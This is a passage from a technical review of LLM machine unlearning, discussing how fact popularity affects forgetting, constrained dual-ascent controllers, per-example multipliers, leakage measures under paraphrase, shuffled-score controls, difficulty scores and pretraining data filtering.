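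Applying more force to popular facts can also be a mistake. In the DUET experiments, it would have suited the LLaMA model as Meta released it, where popular facts lasted longer under gradient ascent. In the fine-tuned version, popular facts already fell much further than rare ones, so extra force would have widened the gap. A method that relies on popularity alone would weight the facts the same way for both versions.

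### Letting a controller set the balance

Most unlearning methods combine the forget and retain losses with a coefficient that somebody fixes in advance, as *SAUL* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work. Constrained methods instead set a limit on one of the losses and adjust the coefficient during the run. For a limit $\varepsilon$ on the retain loss, the problem becomes

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le \varepsilon$$

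Dual ascent solves this by alternating two steps. The first changes the model's weights to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda(\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon)$. The second raises $\lambda$ if the retain loss is above its limit $\varepsilon$ and lowers it otherwise. The model therefore forgets quickly while its other knowledge is intact, and more slowly once that knowledge starts to degrade.

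*BLADE* (2026) uses an asymmetric version of the second step. If the retain loss is above the limit by $d$, $\lambda$ rises by $\rho d$, where $\rho$ is the step size. If the loss is below the limit by $d$, $\lambda$ falls by only $\alpha\rho d$, where $\alpha$ is much smaller than 1. Suppose $\rho = 1$, $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 0.50 and $\lambda$ starts at 1.00. A retain loss of 0.70 raises $\lambda$ to 1.20. If the loss then drops to 0.40, $\lambda$ falls only to 1.19, whereas symmetric updates would have lowered it to 1.10. The slow decline is meant to prevent a cycle, seen in an earlier method with symmetric updates, in which $\lambda$ falls, damage returns and $\lambda$ rises again.

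*BLADE* also sets the limit automatically, as a fraction of the model's average retain loss over a short stretch of training. It needs a bounded forget loss, so it cannot use plain gradient ascent.

An average retain loss can miss damage to closely related facts, which is the damage that matters most when removing popular facts. Peleg and colleagues found that unlearning the Challenger disaster hardly changed general knowledge but cut the model's score on other facts about the shuttle by more than half. If such related facts make up 1 per cent of the retain set, tripling their loss from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the average by only 0.01. A controller would need a separate limit on their loss.

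A single $\lambda$ also applies to the whole forget set, so if removing popular facts causes most of the damage, the controller will slow the removal of rare ones too.

#### A separate multiplier for each fact

*Learning Samples Importance* (2026) puts the limits on the forget examples instead. The method minimises the ordinary loss on a retain set, while each forget example has four constraints of its own, with bounds built around a target for that example. Each constraint has its own multiplier. In the simplest form of dual ascent, if $h_i$ is the quantity the method wants to keep below a bound $b_i$, the multiplier $\mu_i$ follows

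$$\mu_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \mu_i + \eta\,(h_i - b_i)\}$$

Suppose $h_i$ is an answer's log-probability, the bound is −3 (a probability of about 5 per cent) and $\eta$ is 0.01. If a fact's answer stays near a probability of 1 for 100 steps, its multiplier reaches about 3. If the answer starts at a probability of 0.70 and meets the bound within ten steps, the multiplier reaches at most 0.26. The procedure therefore gives the resistant fact more than ten times as much weight as the other, without any information about its popularity.

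This makes popularity scores less necessary. They could still help at the start of a run, before the multipliers have adjusted, or when a fact seems forgotten on the training questions but the model still recalls it when the question is worded differently. The second case is more interesting because Krishnan and colleagues found the frequency effect there, in their planted biographies.

*Learning Samples Importance* replaces the separate multipliers with a small shared network that maps the model's hidden representation of a fact to that fact's four multipliers. The network can then predict multipliers for forget examples it wasn't fitted on. The experiment used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on TOFU's 4,000 questions, with a forget set of 400 questions about 20 authors. These authors are fictional, so their multipliers can't be compared with real-world popularity. Running the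 same procedure on DUET or the OLMo capitals would allow that comparison.

### What a fivefold cut in leakage would mean

Leakage under paraphrase is usually the share of target facts that a model still reveals when the questions are reworded. A fivefold cut could be relative to the model before unlearning or to a rival method, which are very different achievements. For a sense of scale, the table shows results from *Learning What to Forget* (2026) for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model after unlearning 5 per cent of TOFU. The last column divides the original score on paraphrased forget questions by the score after unlearning.

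| Method | Paraphrased forget questions | Retained questions | Reduction in leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 90.5 | 42.9 | – |
| Gradient difference | 68.6 | 36.1 | 1.3-fold |
| SimNPO | 54.6 | 38.8 | 1.7-fold |
| NPO | 47.5 | 38.4 | 1.9-fold |
| ATWU (learned token weights) | 37.5 | 37.1 | 2.4-fold |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 1.1 | complete |

ATWU, the paper's own method, learns how much weight to give each token in an answer. In this setting, cutting the original model's score fivefold would bring it to about 18, much lower than the score of any method that left the model usable. Cutting NPO's score fivefold would bring it below 10. JensUn removed all the knowledge it was meant to remove, but it also destroyed nearly all the knowledge the model was meant to keep.

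A fivefold cut seems less remarkable when compared with results from other settings. When Peleg and colleagues made a Llama model unlearn facts about Steve Jobs's medical history, NPO lowered the share of facts that at least one of their questions revealed from 88 to 16 per cent, a factor of 5.5. The average score on related facts fell only from 62.8 to 60.3. Jobs is famous, and NPO used no popularity weights. JensUn lowered the share to 4 per cent, but 86.8 per cent of the model's replies were gibberish.

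A drop in leakage can therefore come from general damage, as *ShadowBench* shows. It tests models on indirect questions that avoid the target's name, and on separate questions that they should still answer. Llama-3-8B answered every question in both sets correctly before unlearning. After NPO with an extra term to limit changes in the model's output, it answered 35 per cent of the indirect target questions correctly and 36.5 per cent of the others, so the forgetting was barely selective. After the same method, Qwen3-8B answered 64.9 per cent of the target questions correctly and 75.8 per cent of the others, a gap of only about 11 points.

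#### Would shuffled scores do as well?

Even a real fivefold cut would not show that popularity weighting caused it, because a method like AdaPop changes several things at once. The weights can strengthen forgetting overall, they make some facts count more than others, and the controller adjusts the retain term. Any of these changes could help even if the popularity scores contained no useful information.

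The obvious control is to shuffle the popularity scores among the facts. The forget set keeps the same weights, but a famous fact may get a small one and an obscure fact a large one. Suppose a baseline leaks 50 per cent of the facts, the full method 10 per cent and the shuffled version 15 per cent. Matching the weights to popularity would then account for only five points of the 40-point improvement. If the shuffled version leaked 40 per cent, matching would account for 30 points.

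Shuffling popularity scores across a mixed set of facts can remove more than information about popularity. If the answers to popular facts are mostly countries and the answers to obscure ones are mostly people's names, the original scores also indicate which relation a fact belongs to. Shuffling only among facts with the same relation and similar answer lengths would avoid this problem. Another useful control replaces each popularity score with the probability the model gives the answer before unlearning, since a developer can measure that directly and may not need Wikipedia.

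DUET's results suggest that real scores would work better than shuffled ones when popular facts are harder to remove than less popular ones, as in the released LLaMA model under gradient ascent. In the fine-tuned version, shuffled scores might well work better, because the real ones would strengthen removal for facts that were already being forgotten fastest.

### Reading difficulty from the model itself

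Fan and colleagues designed SimNPO to avoid NPO's unnecessary updates on weakly memorised items. They also say that NPO doesn't unlearn strongly memorised items enough. They divided a TOFU forget set into the two kinds and compared the results for each with a model retrained without the forget set.

Multiplying SimNPO's weight by $1-p$, the gradient-ascent push on the answer's logit, shows how much the weight changes the balance. The next table gives this product for one-token answers at the start of unlearning, with SimNPO's margin set to zero.

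| Starting probability | NPO | SimNPO, $\beta = 1$ | SimNPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

NPO initially pushes the weakest answer 95 times as hard as the strongest. SimNPO with $\beta = 1$ reduces this ratio to about nine by pushing weak answers less, without pushing strong answers more. The weakest answer therefore still gets a larger push than the strongest, and an answer with probability 0.70 gets about 25 times the push of one with probability 0.99.

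With $\beta = 0.1$, the correction nearly vanishes, which may be one reason why frequent capitals were still harder to remove with SimNPO in Krishnan and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments are the most direct test of whether SimNPO's weighting removes the effect of frequency, and they suggest that it does not, at least at the settings tested. A run with a larger $\beta$ would be more informative.

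Whether SimNPO improves on NPO depends on the measure. In *Learning What to Forget*, NPO did better on paraphrases, removing 47.5 per cent of the original score on the target questions compared with SimNPO's 39.7 per cent, while the two lost similar amounts of retained knowledge. SimNPO did slightly better on extraction strength, which measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest word for word. The gap in extraction strength between retained and target answers was 0.568 for SimNPO and 0.543 for NPO. The paraphrase result matters more for factual recall because verbatim completion is easier to suppress.

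*CATNIP* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) also uses the model to set the strength of forgetting. It re-weights the individual terms of the loss with an adaptive reference model. Because it weights each token separately, it can treat the name in an answer differently from the common words around it, whereas a popularity score has to apply to the whole fact.

#### Two difficulty scores

The memory removal difficulty score from *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* is based on how much an answer's log-probability changes when the model's weights change slightly. The same shift in logits changes the log-probability of a confident answer less, so the score must depend partly on the answer's starting probability, which takes much less compute to obtain. The score would add information beyond that probability if it also reflected how far the same weight change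 moves each answer's logit. A researcher could test this by comparing frequent and rare facts with the same starting probability, to see whether the frequent ones score as harder to remove and whether they then take longer to remove.

*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* instead scores difficulty using the circuits inside the network that produce an answer. Circuits could in principle reveal several separate routes to the same fact, which a single probability can't, and that would make the score a good test of the redundancy argument. But the score could also disagree with popularity. Merullo and colleagues found that models often handle frequent relations with a nearly linear calculation, so a score that treated simple circuits as easy to remove would rate popular facts as easy.

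A researcher could test how either score relates to popularity by predicting how much of each fact survives removal, first from starting probability alone and then with the difficulty score and popularity added. If popularity improves the prediction beyond what the other two achieve, it contains information that a method using only the model would miss.

A developer with a good difficulty score still has to choose whether to apply stronger removal to difficult facts, leave them until last, or decide that removing them isn't worthwhile. Stronger removal makes the most sense when the developer must remove every item on a list. If a partial result is acceptable, the same amount of computation may remove more facts if used on the easy ones.

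### Filtering before training

A developer who knows in advance which facts a model should lack can remove them from the training text. Frequency matters here too, because every filter misses some passages. The next table shows the effect of a filter that catches 99 per cent of passages on the median capital in each of Krishnan and colleagues' high-count and low-count groups.

| | High-count capital | Low-count capital |
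|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrences in Dolma | 1,749,344 | 4,897 |
| Left after filtering | about 17,500 | about 49 |
| Statements of the fact left, if 1 in 10 passages states it | about 1,750 | about 5 |
| Statements left, if 1 in 100 does | about 175 | fewer than 1 |

After filtering, the high-count capital would still co-occur with its country about 3.6 times as often as the low-count capital did with no filter. To cut its co-occurrences to 49, the filter would have to catch all but 28 of every million passages.

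The last two rows matter because not every co-occurrence states the fact. Even the lowest figure for the high-count capital, 175, is well above the few dozen mentions needed in a corpus of Dolma's size, according to Chang and colleagues' estimate. The low-count capital falls below that level under either assumption. The same filter could therefore prevent a model from learning the rare fact but only somewhat weaken its knowledge of the popular one.

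Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rises by about ten points with each tenfold increase in relevant documents. If that relationship is causal, cutting the documents by a factor of 100 would lower accuracy by roughly 20 points.

The passages a filter misses tend to resemble each other, whereas the arithmetic assumes they are random. A filter that searches for "France" near "Paris" will catch nearly every encyclopedia entry but miss texts that say "the country's capital" and then describe the Louvre. If it misses one copy of a widely copied page, it will also miss every identical copy. The surviving passages may also use unusual wordings or other languages, so a model could still learn the fact but recall it less easily when asked a plain English question.

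Removing a single fact from the training data deletes little text. If each of the 1.75 million co-occurrences for the high-count capital were in a separate 1,000-token document, deleting those documents would remove about 1.75 billion tokens, or 0.06 per cent of Dolma's roughly 3 trillion. But almost all of the lost text would concern one country. A model trained without any document that mentions both France and Paris would know much less about French history, politics and art. Unlearning can cause the same kind of collateral damage.

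Filtering also removes more text as the number of target facts grows. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment greatly reduced recall of frequently mentioned facts, so thorough filtering can work, but it removed about 30 per cent of their corpus. Deleting only the sentences that state the fact would preserve far more text, but the filter would have to detect every wording of it, and the model could still infer the answer from the remaining text.
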